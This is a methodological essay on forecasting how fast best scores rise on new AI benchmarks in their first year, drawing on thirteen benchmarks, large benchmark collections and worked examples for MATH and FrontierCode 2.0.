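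About 24% of HLE questions are multiple choice with five or more options, so blind guessing on those alone would give a score of up to 4.8%. GPT-4o (2.7%), Grok 2 (3.0%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (4.6%) all scored below that. These models surely knew something about the subjects, but HLE's filter had removed many of the questions they could have answered through knowledge or luck.

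Filtering explains why a benchmark's launch scores are low, but by itself it's a poor guide to how long they will stay low. Scores rose quickly on HLE, and on LAMBADA and SWAG in the earlier period, which fits the idea that filtered benchmarks may rise quickly because a new model makes different mistakes from the models used in the filter. However, ZeroBench had the strictest filter of all and the smallest gain.

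The largest change in the models was the arrival of reasoning models like o3. OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, the full version of o1 scored 76 to 77%, up from 54% for the best earlier model. The twelve-month score in the table is the 78.3% that OpenAI reported in September for o1-preview with a majority vote. Reasoning models set the twelve-month records on at least five of the eight benchmarks, so the eight gains are far from independent. If o1 had come twelve months later, the first-year gains on several of these benchmarks would have been smaller.

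Finally, companies work directly on the benchmarks they advertise. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first when it announced a model, and that some people's job was to raise the score. OpenAI trained o3 on the public practice puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, which the rules allowed. People also targeted benchmarks before 2022, and nearly every record on LAMBADA and SQuAD came from a system built for that test. The effort now has more money behind it and goes to fewer benchmarks. A forecaster might reasonably expect a smaller gain on a test that no company has a reason to report.

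### Have first-year gains sped up?

With eight benchmarks, the lower quartile is the midpoint of the second- and third-lowest values, and the upper quartile is the midpoint of the second- and third-highest. The 24-month figures for the recent period cover only the first five benchmarks, and four of those five figures are lower bounds.

| Gain in points | 12 months, 2016–2022 | 12 months, 2023–2025 | 24 months, 2016–2022 | 24 months, 2023–2024 |
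|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 12 | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| Lower quartile | 5 | 18.8 | 27.1 | 48 |
| Median | 27.1 | 27.9 | 38.7 | 55.0 |
| Upper quartile | 31.7 | 40.8 | 43.4 | 60.4 |
| Highest | 44.3 | 80.6 | 48.4 | 64.5 |
| Gained over 40 points | 1 of 5 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gained under 10 points | 2 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The median first-year gain is almost the same in the two periods. The most noticeable difference is at the low end, where none of the recent benchmarks had a first-year gain as small as those of MMLU and MATH, though the Remote Labor Index may yet be an exception. One would expect this difference if strong new models now come out every few months instead of once or twice a year.

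The other measures moved in opposite directions. The median share of the gap closed in the first year fell from 48% to 30%, while the median change in log-odds rose from 1.52 to 2.44 for the seven recent benchmarks that have one. Both differences come largely from lower launch scores, whose median fell from 44% to 6%. A gain of 28 points closes half the gap for a benchmark that starts at 44%, but only 30% of it for one that starts at 6%. The same gain changes the log-odds more when the starting score is near zero.

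We can also compare the periods by pairing every recent benchmark with every earlier one and counting how often the recent one gained more. If first-year gains had not changed, we would expect the recent benchmark to have gained more in about half the pairs.

| Measure | Recent benchmark gained more |
|---|---|
| Points | 24 of 40 pairs |
| Share of the gap to 100% | 20 of 40 pairs |
| Change in log-odds, corrected | 27 of 35 pairs |

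With so few cases, chance alone could plausibly produce even the last result. Launch scores also reflect filtering, which doesn't measure how fast AI improves, so the first-year record doesn't show a clear speed-up.

Scores on the recent benchmarks seem to rise faster in the second year. The median gain over 24 months was 55.0 points, compared with 38.7 for the older benchmarks, and the median share of the gap closed was 69%, compared with 52%. Lower launch scores can't explain the increase in the share. On GPQA Diamond, OSWorld, FrontierMath and the full SWE-bench, the best score rose at least another 12 points in the second year, whereas it rose 4 on LAMBADA and 7 on SQuAD. A forecaster who expected a big first jump to be followed by a lull, as it usually was on the older benchmarks, would have underestimated most of the recent ones.

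First-year gains also appear to be larger on the newest benchmarks. The median gain is 25.9 points for the five benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, and 42 points for the three from 2025. Three follow-up benchmarks fit this pattern. For example, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 47 points in its first year, while scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from September 2025, rose from 23.3% at launch to 80.3% by June 2026.

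The third follow-up is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, 50 problems on the scale of short research projects. The best model solved about 6% of them in July 2025. Ten months later, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a system with no compute limit had solved 23 of 48, or 48%. That score was closer to the highest achievable score than it appeared, because some of the problems had errors. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 review corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more.

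Adding all three follow-ups to the recent sample would raise its median gain from 27.9 to 39.5 points. They don't belong in the main count, because they overlap with benchmarks already in it, and because people are more likely to create follow-ups to benchmarks whose scores rose fast. But a forecaster working on a new coding or mathematics benchmark from a well-known group would be right to give them some weight.

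Across the two periods combined, benchmarks with launch scores under 10% had a slightly higher median first-year gain than the others, but their gains varied much more. Seven of the thirteen benchmarks launched under 10%. Their median gain was 30 points, and their gains ranged from 0 on MATH to more than 80 on ARC-AGI-2. The other six had a median gain of 26.5 points and a range of 5 to 39.5.

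## What large collections of benchmarks show, and what they leave out

The thirteen benchmarks in the two tables of first-year gains are all fairly well known. If benchmarks become well known because their scores rise quickly, the median gain of about 27 points is too high for a new benchmark. Using a much larger collection could reduce this bias. Researchers have built several, but none measures first-year gains, and each leaves out many benchmarks for reasons related to how their scores rose.

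### Score curves from Papers With Code

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, the website Evans had suggested for this purpose. They gathered best scores from 2008 to mid-2021 on 3,765 benchmarks, about two-thirds in computer vision and the rest in language. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more dates.

They then sorted the longer histories by shape, keeping only best-score curves with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. One benchmark can have several curves because researchers may score it in several ways, such as exact match and F1 on SQuAD. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 at its lowest score to 1 at its highest, and resampled all the curves to the same length.

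A self-organising map, a type of neural network, grouped the curves. It starts with a few random template curves. At each step, the program picks a real curve and moves the closest template slightly towards it. After 50,000 steps, each template resembles a group of real curves, and every real curve goes into the group of its nearest template.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
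| Early rise, then levelling off | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

LAMBADA's first two years look like the levelling-off group, and ARC-AGI-1 from 2020 to 2024 looks like the late-burst group. So a long flat period followed by a jump is fairly common, even among benchmarks used enough to produce five records. Ott and colleagues also found that gains on particular tasks usually followed no clear pattern, and concluded that progress was rather unpredictable.

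But the rescaling removes the size and duration of each rise, which a forecaster needs. A rise from 40% to 44% over eight years gets the same height and length as a rise from 7% to 90% over two. The 43% in the table therefore isn't the probability that a new benchmark's score will rise steadily in its first year, and the 22% isn't the probability that it will stay flat.

The same problem affects the formula that Ott and colleagues used to compare individual jumps. They defined the relative improvement of the *i*th record as

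*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁)/(*M* − *A*)

where *R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous one, *A* is the first score on file and *M* is the last and highest. The values for one benchmark add up to 1.

LAMBADA's jump from 7.3% to 49.0% had a relative improvement of 41.7/41.7, or 1, in February 2017, when 49.0% was the highest score. By November 2019 the record was 63.7%, and the relative improvement of the same jump had fallen to 41.7/56.4, or 0.74. Once the record reaches 90%, it is 0.50. The value falls because later progress makes the jump a smaller part of the total gain. Nobody knows *M* on launch day, and a forecaster who did would already know most of what they were trying to predict. The share of the gap to 100% that the jump closed avoids this problem, because it stays at 45% whatever happens later.

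Hindsight was not a problem for Ott and colleagues' own purpose, which was to map when the large advances on each task came. They found a slight cluster of large improvements on language tasks in 2018 and 2019, when BERT and GPT-2 were released.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, from one month to nine and a half years old, to find out how many could still separate the best language models. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅. They first estimate the uncertainty in each score from the number of test questions, *n*:

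SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*)

Then they divide the gap between the two scores by the uncertainty in that gap, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/√(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²)

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The uncertainty in the gap is about 4 points, so *R* is 0.49 and *S* is 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues call values of *S* from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more very high.

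The usual standard error has *n* where this one has √*n*. Akhtar and colleagues made the change to keep a few enormous test sets from dominating the results, but it greatly affects the index. With *n*, the uncertainty in the example falls to 0.4 points, *R* rises to 4.9, and the index is practically zero. When they used *n* on their own data, the benchmarks ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of their five categories.

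With the √*n* version, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released within the past 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The index measures how tightly the top scores cluster, not how far or how fast they have risen, so the 42.9% is not the share of new benchmarks that AI systems nearly solve within two years. On ZeroBench's launch day, every leading model scored zero, so the gap between first and fifth place was also zero, which gives an index of 1, the highest possible value. By contrast, if the best score on a 400-question benchmark rose from 5% to 85% in a year and the fifth-best model was at 55%, the index would be 0.008, in the lowest category.

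Akhtar and colleagues distinguish these situations in principle. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top scores are also close to its ceiling, and use "stagnation" for scores that cluster further down. They give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that later ended. But their formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model has always reached it, and the formula doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

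The sample also provides only limited evidence about benchmark design. Private test sets made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. Larger test sets were associated with lower saturation, partly because of how saturation is calculated, since more questions reduce the estimated uncertainty and so increase *R*. Benchmarks written by experts looked somewhat more durable than others of similar age, though they also tended to be newer.

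A fixed threshold is closer to what a forecaster wants. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) found that scores had reached 80% on 27 of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to report results. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and two were older tests of video understanding.

By August 2025, when they gathered their data, nearly every pre-2024 benchmark on their list had passed 80%. They did not measure how long that took, and the list includes only benchmarks that at least one of the three companies had chosen to report.

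### Who gets into a collection

Many benchmarks never attract any follow-up work. Among the language datasets that first appeared on Papers With Code in 2018, the most popular 22% featured in as many papers as the other 78% combined. If nobody tries a benchmark after launch, its first-year gain is zero. Leaving these benchmarks out makes the base rate too high.

The effect could be large. Suppose half of all new benchmarks have no new record in their first year, and the other half have gains like those of the thirteen in this sample. Three of the thirteen gained more than 40 points, so the chance of such a gain would fall from 23% to 12%, and the median gain would be zero. Half is probably too high, since a benchmark with results from only two dates may still have had a big gain between them.

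But people usually forecast scores on a benchmark they expect researchers to use, not one chosen at random, and some signs of future use are visible on launch day. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had a dedicated leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Being part of a competition made no clear difference. If a benchmark has none of these advantages and no AI company has a reason to report scores on it, a forecaster should put much more probability on a gain of zero.

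Missing results bias the record in the opposite direction, because they can only make the best score look lower than it was. To estimate how many best scores Papers With Code had failed to record, Ott and colleagues chose 20 datasets at random and read a random 365 of the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. Fourteen reported a new best score, which implies about 291 in the whole set. Papers With Code had recorded 95, or about a third. Because this estimate depends on only fourteen papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

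The minimum of five results removes both the slowest histories and the most abrupt ones, so the curves that remain look smoother than progress on benchmarks really is. A benchmark whose best score never moves has only one entry in its best-score curve, however many groups have tried to beat it, so it can't meet the minimum. Nor can a benchmark whose scores go from very low to very high in two or three leaps. MATH had only two entries in its first sixteen months, and one of them was the launch score.

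The thirteen benchmarks in this sample also had to meet a minimum requirement of having a dated best score from about twelve months after launch. Such a score is easier to find for a benchmark on which companies have good results to announce than for one like the Remote Labor Index.

Editors can also leave out slow benchmarks on purpose. For the 2023 edition of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, researchers analysed about 50 benchmarks and included just over 20. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the report's steering committee, said that most of the benchmarks had shown minimal progress, so the team left some out. Her main example was ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which the best score was already 91% and rose only 0.1 points in 2022. If most of the omitted benchmarks were like ImageNet, their omission hides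 slow progress near the ceiling, which has little bearing on first-year gains.

Deveci and Ataman also write that companies tend to report a benchmark less often, or stop reporting it, once their models score highly on it. This mostly removes scores from later years and leaves the first year intact. It would be more serious if companies also avoided benchmarks on which their models did badly, because those benchmarks might never enter the public record.

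In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks. Only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and a disproportionate share of those scores came from popular models and benchmarks. After they merged near-duplicates and required at least 15 scores per model and eight per benchmark, the collection shrank to 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

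| Collection | Benchmarks at the start | Benchmarks kept | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues | 3,765 | 654 | Five best-score entries over a year or more |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 190 from company reports, plus others from the literature | 60 | Use in five company reports (for the 190) and up-to-date scores |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 316 | 133 | Scores for at least eight models |
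| Stanford HAI | About 50 | Just over 20 | Enough recent progress, in some cases |

FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 attracted attention at launch because they were hard, before anyone knew how quickly scores would rise. LAMBADA, by contrast, is in this sample because Evans remembered its rapid first year. The bias toward benchmarks with fast progress is therefore probably a bigger problem in the older half of the sample than in the newer half.

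A forecaster can roughly correct for this selection by guessing how much less likely a slow benchmark was to get into the collection. Two of the thirteen benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, gained less than 10 points in their first year. If such benchmarks were half as likely to be included as the others, each should count twice, or three times if they were a third as likely.

| Chance of inclusion for slow benchmarks | Gained under 10 points | Gained over 40 points |
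|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 15% | 23% |
| Half | 27% | 20% |
| One third | 35% | 18% |

Nobody has measured the real ratio, so these are only illustrations. They show that the correction changes the probability of a small gain much more than the probability of a very large one. Even if the sample is quite badly skewed, a gain of more than 40 points remains a realistic possibility.

### Why a thousand benchmarks are not a thousand cases

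Even a complete collection would contain less information than its size suggests, because a single new model can raise the best score on many benchmarks at once. Five of the eight recent benchmarks in this sample came out between August 2024 and March 2025, so the first year of each includes April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini.

Several researchers have measured how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare in pairs. All 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82, so models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the others.

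Krakauer then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. For the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), one combination accounted for 90% of the variation, so a single number for each model came close to determining its scores on all five tests.

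Part of that result is trivial, because later models are better at nearly everything. A steady, predictable trend also wouldn't cause forecasting errors on different benchmarks to be correlated. Krakauer therefore removed each benchmark's linear trend over time and looked at whether models scored above or below it. One combination still accounted for 77% of the variation, and the average correlation was 0.71. So a model that is surprisingly good for its release date on one benchmark tends to be surprisingly good on the others, which makes first-year gains depend on each other.

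These figures come from small samples. Krakauer's table contains only 42% of the possible scores, and Krakauer treats most of the findings as provisional. But the larger collection shows a similar pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation wherever they had complete scores. They could also predict a model's other published scores, with a median error of 3.9 points, from its scores on five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

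Scores that move together can rise at different rates. In Krakauer's data, the trend was 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH.

A standard formula shows what dependence does to a sample. If *m* first-year gains have an average correlation of ρ with each other, then for estimating the average gain they are worth about as much as

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Krakauer's 0.71 would be the wrong value for ρ, because it compares scores across models, not gains across benchmarks that came out in different years. No measured value for first-year gains seems to exist, so the table tries several.

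| Average correlation | 13 benchmarks are worth | 1,000 benchmarks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.2 between benchmarks' gains, going from thirteen benchmarks to a thousand would add the equivalent of about one independent case. Benchmarks released several years apart share fewer model releases, so their gains should be less correlated. Adding five benchmarks from 2017, 2019 or 2022, years missing from the sample, would therefore be more informative than adding another five from 2025.

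The same dependence affects anyone who uses the base rate for several forecasts at once. If ten benchmarks come out this spring and a much better model follows in the autumn, all ten forecasts will probably be too low.

### The state of the public archives

Evans originally suggested plotting many benchmark histories from Papers With Code, which is harder to do now than it was in 2022. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down around July 24 or 25, 2025, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* by Codesota, one of several sites intended to replace it. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that the old address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers, without the leaderboards.

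Anyone can still download the old data, including the tables of results, from Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, and there is another copy on GitHub. This data remains the best starting point for benchmarks from before mid-2025, although it has the same gaps that Ott and colleagues found.

An engineer at Hugging Face launched a new version of Papers with Code in May 2026. Niels (2026) reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that it had about 3,000 results a week later. In a Hacker News post, Niels explained that the site so far covered only high-impact papers already known to have the best results. This selection is reasonable for looking up the current leader but very poorly suited to measuring past progress, because it omits benchmarks on which nobody has made progress and the lower scores of earlier systems.

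The broadest new archive is Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the archive had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. That is only about 0.4% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Every Eval Ever keeps conflicting results side by side, with any available details about how each was obtained. Batzner and colleagues give the example of Meta's language model LLaMA 65B, for which different sources report MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8%. The difference came from the software used to run the test. This 15-point gap is three times MMLU's first-year gain, so a careless choice between two such entries could change a benchmark's place in the distribution.

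For recent benchmarks, the most convenient source is probably Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024). The data is free to download, and the accompanying software includes an example script for tracking the best model on a benchmark over time. Epoch AI also combines many of these scores into a single index of model capability, and its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the index. To be included, a model must have at least four scores and have been released in 2023 or later.

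LAMBADA is one of the 59 benchmarks, but every model in the index came out more than six years after LAMBADA did, so the index doesn't show how much scores rose in its first year. A forecaster still has to find that in the original papers.

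## Writing down the prior, with worked examples

Suppose a new benchmark has open questions and a launch score of 10%. To use the record, a forecaster has to turn thirteen past gains into a probability for every score the benchmark might reach in a year, including scores that no past gain would produce.

Log-odds suit this calculation, because adding a gain in log-odds can never take a score past 100%. ZeroBench launched at zero and so has no log-odds gain. The other twelve gains, corrected for guessing and in order of size, are 0, 0.33, 0.93, 1.48, 1.52, 1.67, 2.39, 2.44, 2.61, 2.65, 3.14 and 4.88. (The 0.93 is Cybench's lower bound, treated here as exact.)

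### Three constructions

The simplest method is to read percentiles off the sorted list. The median gain is halfway between 1.67 and 2.39, or 2.03. A score of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, so the median forecast is −2.20 + 2.03 = −0.17. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds *x* back to a score, which here is 46%.

This method estimates extreme outcomes poorly. If the new benchmark is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 1 in 13 chance (7.7%) of gaining more than all twelve earlier ones. The 95th percentile is therefore above the largest gain on record, and the list doesn't show how far above. The list would need 19 benchmarks for its largest gain to reach the 95th percentile.

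The second construction fits a smooth curve to the gains. Their mean is 2.00 and their standard deviation, *s*, is 1.32. The spread to use for the next benchmark is

*s*·√(1 + 1/*n*) = 1.32 × √(1 + 1/12) = 1.38

The 1 under the root accounts for the variation between individual benchmarks, and the 1/*n* accounts for the error in the mean, which is estimated from only *n* cases. Because *s* is also estimated from a small sample, the right curve is a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. With twelve cases, its 5th and 95th percentiles are 1.796 spreads either side of the mean, at −0.47 and 4.48. The upper one corresponds to a score of 91%. The lower one is impossible because a best score never falls, so the 9% of the curve below zero becomes the probability of no change.

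The third construction treats "almost no change" and "large jump" as separate outcomes. Two of the thirteen benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, gained less than 10 points. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each kind, so a small sample never gives a probability of 0% or 100%. The chance of almost no change is then (2 + 1)/(13 + 2), or 20%, which can be spread evenly over gains of 0 to 10 points. The other 80% follows a t-distribution, cut off below 10 points and fitted to the ten larger gains for which log-odds can be computed.

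For the benchmark that launches at 10%, the three constructions give these forecasts.

| Construction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of 50% or more | Chance of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 10% | 46% | above 94% | 50% | 8% |
| t-distribution | 10% | 45% | 91% | 45% | 14% |
| Mixture | 13% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 15% |

They largely agree. The mixture is the easiest to adjust, because a forecaster who has reason to expect a slow first year can raise one number without changing the others.

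### Widening for dependence

All three constructions treat the past gains as independent, although the same few models produced many of them. This causes two errors. The mean is less reliable than *n* cases suggest, and the standard deviation is too small, because benchmarks that share a model release resemble each other more than the next benchmark will resemble them. If the past gains have an average correlation of ρ with each other, and the next year's models bring fresh luck, the spread becomes

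*s*·√((1 + 1/*n*ₑ)/(1 − ρ))

where *n*ₑ is the number of independent cases that the sample is worth, which comes from the earlier formula for dependent gains. With ρ at 0.2, which is a guess, twelve benchmarks are worth 3.75 and the spread grows from 1.38 to 1.67.

With the t-distribution, this raises the 95th percentile from 91% to 94%, the chance of reaching 80% from 14% to 18%, and the chance of no change from 9% to 13%. With empirical quantiles, the chance that the new benchmark gains more than all twelve others rises from 7.7% to about 11%, assuming log-odds gains are roughly normal.

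In the mixture, the thirteen cases now count as 3.8, of which 0.6 are slow, so Laplace's rule gives a 27% chance of almost no change instead of 20%. The curve for large jumps also widens, and the 95th percentile rises from 90% to 93%. The medians move by at most about 3 points, so accounting for dependence mainly means putting more probability on extreme outcomes.

### MATH in August 2021

When the contest opened in August 2021, five months after MATH was launched, the best score on the benchmark was still 6.9%. It had to rise by 2.60 in log-odds to reach 50% by the end of June 2022.

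Five of the benchmarks in the record had already completed a first year, in which LAMBADA gained 2.61, HellaSwag about 2.25, SWAG 1.67, SQuAD 1.52 and SuperGLUE about 1.20. MMLU was a month short of a full year. The contest left a little under eleven months, but most of these benchmarks had made nearly all their first-year gains by that age, so the twelve-month figures are close enough to use.

Only one of the five, LAMBADA, had gained enough, and just barely, so the empirical chance is 20%. The t-distribution has a mean of 1.85 and a spread of 0.62, which puts the target 1.2 spreads above the mean. With five cases, the chance of exceeding the target is 15%, and it stays at 15% if MMLU's eleven months are counted as a full year. A correlation of 0.2 raises the t-distribution's estimate to 18%. The mixture also gives about 15%.

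| Forecast for June 2022, made in August 2021 | Median | Chance of 50% or more | Chance of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 12.7% | under 5% | under 5% |
| t-distribution, five benchmarks | 32% | 15% | 1% |
| Same, with a correlation of 0.2 | 32% | 18% | 2% |

The prior would have assigned at least three times as much probability to the actual result as the contest did, but it would not have made 50.3% the expected outcome.

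It also has a serious flaw, which is easy to miss because the score did rise. Minerva came out on the last possible day. Had it come out a day later, the score would have stayed at 6.9%, and the t-distribution gives that outcome only a 2% chance. All five benchmarks in the data were well known and had fast first years, so the data include no example of a slow one. A forecaster in 2021 had reasons outside this data to expect a slow year, including MATH's small training set, the lack of a method that worked on similar problems, and five months without a new record. If these had persuaded the forecaster to raise the chance of almost no change from the mixture's 14% to 50%, the chance of a score of at least 50% would have fallen to 8%, which is still higher than in the contest's forecast.

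Evans thought a score of 80% or higher deserved more than a 5% chance, but the five benchmarks put it at 1% or 2%. He based his argument on the content of the test, not on past gains. Later data give his view more support. A t-distribution fitted to the eleven log-odds gains now known for benchmarks other than MATH gives a 9% chance of going from 6.9% to 80% within a year, and a 38% chance of reaching 50%. ARC-AGI-2 made such a jump, from about 4% to 84.6%.

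### FrontierCode 2.0 in November 2026

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, introduced a benchmark that tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI system's changes. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Some of the grading criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

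Claude Opus 5.5 set the launch score of 45.5%. Less than two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

A forecast has to specify whose version of the test it covers. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses its own implementation, with 132 tasks and three attempts averaged for each. The forecast also has to specify the compute setting, because scores vary with it, and more computation doesn't always raise them. Fable 5.2 scored lower on its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 a task, than on the setting just below it. The 41.1% score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came from a medium setting. This forecast is for the highest published score on Cognition's version, at any setting, by October 27, 2027.

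The full sample doesn't help much in choosing the centre of this forecast, because the three measures of gain give different results. The median gain in points gives a score of 73%, the median share of the gap gives 62%, and the mean log-odds gain gives 86%. Most benchmarks in the sample had launch scores far below 45%, and a gain from near zero doesn't carry over directly to a benchmark that starts near the middle of the scale.

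Seven benchmarks in the record had launch scores between 33% and 71%. They include HellaSwag and SWE-bench Verified, which are follow-ups to earlier benchmarks, but FrontierCode 2.0 is also a follow-up. For each benchmark, the last column shows the score that would result from closing the same share of the gap, starting from a launch score of 45.5%.

| Benchmark | Launch | After 12 months | Share of the gap closed | Same share on FrontierCode 2.0 |
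|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.3% | about 85% | 72% | 84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 80.2% | 70% | 84% |
| SWAG | 59.2% | 86.3% | 66% | 82% |
| SQuAD | 51.0% | 82.7% | 65% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 78.3% | 65% | 81% |
| SuperGLUE | about 71% | about 89% | 62% | 79% |
| MMLU | 44% | 49% | 9% | 50% |

Scores on six of the seven benchmarks closed between 62% and 72% of the gap, a surprisingly narrow range, while scores on MMLU closed 9%. Seven famous benchmarks are weak evidence for a pattern, and four of them are multiple-choice tests whose launch scores fall to between 18% and 46% after correction for guessing. Still, the cases agree with each other far better than the three measures did on the full sample.

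The constructions now give almost the same median.

| Construction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | below 50% | 81% | above 84% |
| t-distribution | 49% | 81% | 95% |
| Same, with a correlation of 0.2 | 49% | 81% | 96% |
| Mixture | 49% | 81% | 93% |

The 5th percentiles are all close to 49% because the best score has already reached 49.1% and can't fall below it.

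### Questions that should move the prior

Some facts known about a benchmark on launch day justify departing from the base rate. Nobody has measured how large these departures should be, so they should be modest. A shift of half a unit of log-odds is already big, since it would move the FrontierCode median from 81% to either 72% or 88%.

The forecast should depend on how many methods the launch results cover. LAMBADA's launch results left out a promising kind of model, which was a reason to expect a larger gain. For FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition tested leading models from several companies and reported each one at its best setting, so an existing model is less likely to do far better once someone tries it. This lowers the forecast a little.

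Filtering against current models makes a launch score less informative. Of two heavily filtered benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam gained 42 points in its first year and ZeroBench about 12. Filtering therefore justifies widening the distribution and shifting it slightly upward, but not counting on a jump. It matters most when the launch score is close to zero, so it would make little difference to the forecast for a benchmark that launched at 45.5%.

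On some tests, learning one basic skill lets a model solve many more items. Evans's example for MATH was arithmetic. On FrontierCode, the equivalent might be the habit of carrying a change through the whole project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which launched the first version, describes a task that requires every warning message in a program to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was identical, but the solution failed because consistent use of the new function was a blocking criterion.

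Blocking criteria make scores sensitive to small improvements. If a task has five of them and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently, it passes the task 59% of the time. At 95%, it passes 77% of the time. FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than its predecessor, many of them for things a careful programmer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. A model that became generally more thorough could gain on many tasks at once, which raises the forecast and widens its range.

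Competition between AI companies also pushes scores up, as it probably did on SWE-bench Verified. Companies have good reason to compete on FrontierCode 2.0 too, because it makes up a third of Artificial Analysis' coding agent index and Anthropic reported a score on it within two weeks. Lu and colleagues kept the tasks of the first version private but offered to evaluate any developer's model.

Cognition also competes on its own benchmark, FrontierCode. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model that the company trained from Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, and reports that it scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1. On version 2.0, which came out the next month, the gain was 6.2 points, so the extra training helped on the newer tasks as well.

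The first version shows how quickly this competition can raise scores. On its Main set of 100 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% at launch on June 8, 2026. LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists 46.3% for Claude Fable 5 in the same month. That figure must also be for the Main set, because it doesn't fit the scores on the other two sets. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best score rose from 13.4% to 29.3%, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. By late October, the best score on the revised version, 1.1, was 54.6%.

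Errors in a benchmark lower the upper end of the forecast. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified the most visible example of a long-standing problem, and argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. A forecaster could use this information to estimate the highest achievable score.

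The evidence is mixed, but excellent programmers might well score less than 100% on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition audited the tasks closely, and in 80% of them the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Lu and colleagues found 81% fewer grading errors in the first version than in other leading benchmarks, though they were judging their own work. However, part of the score depends on the taste of particular maintainers, and in the first version a language model judged some of the criteria.

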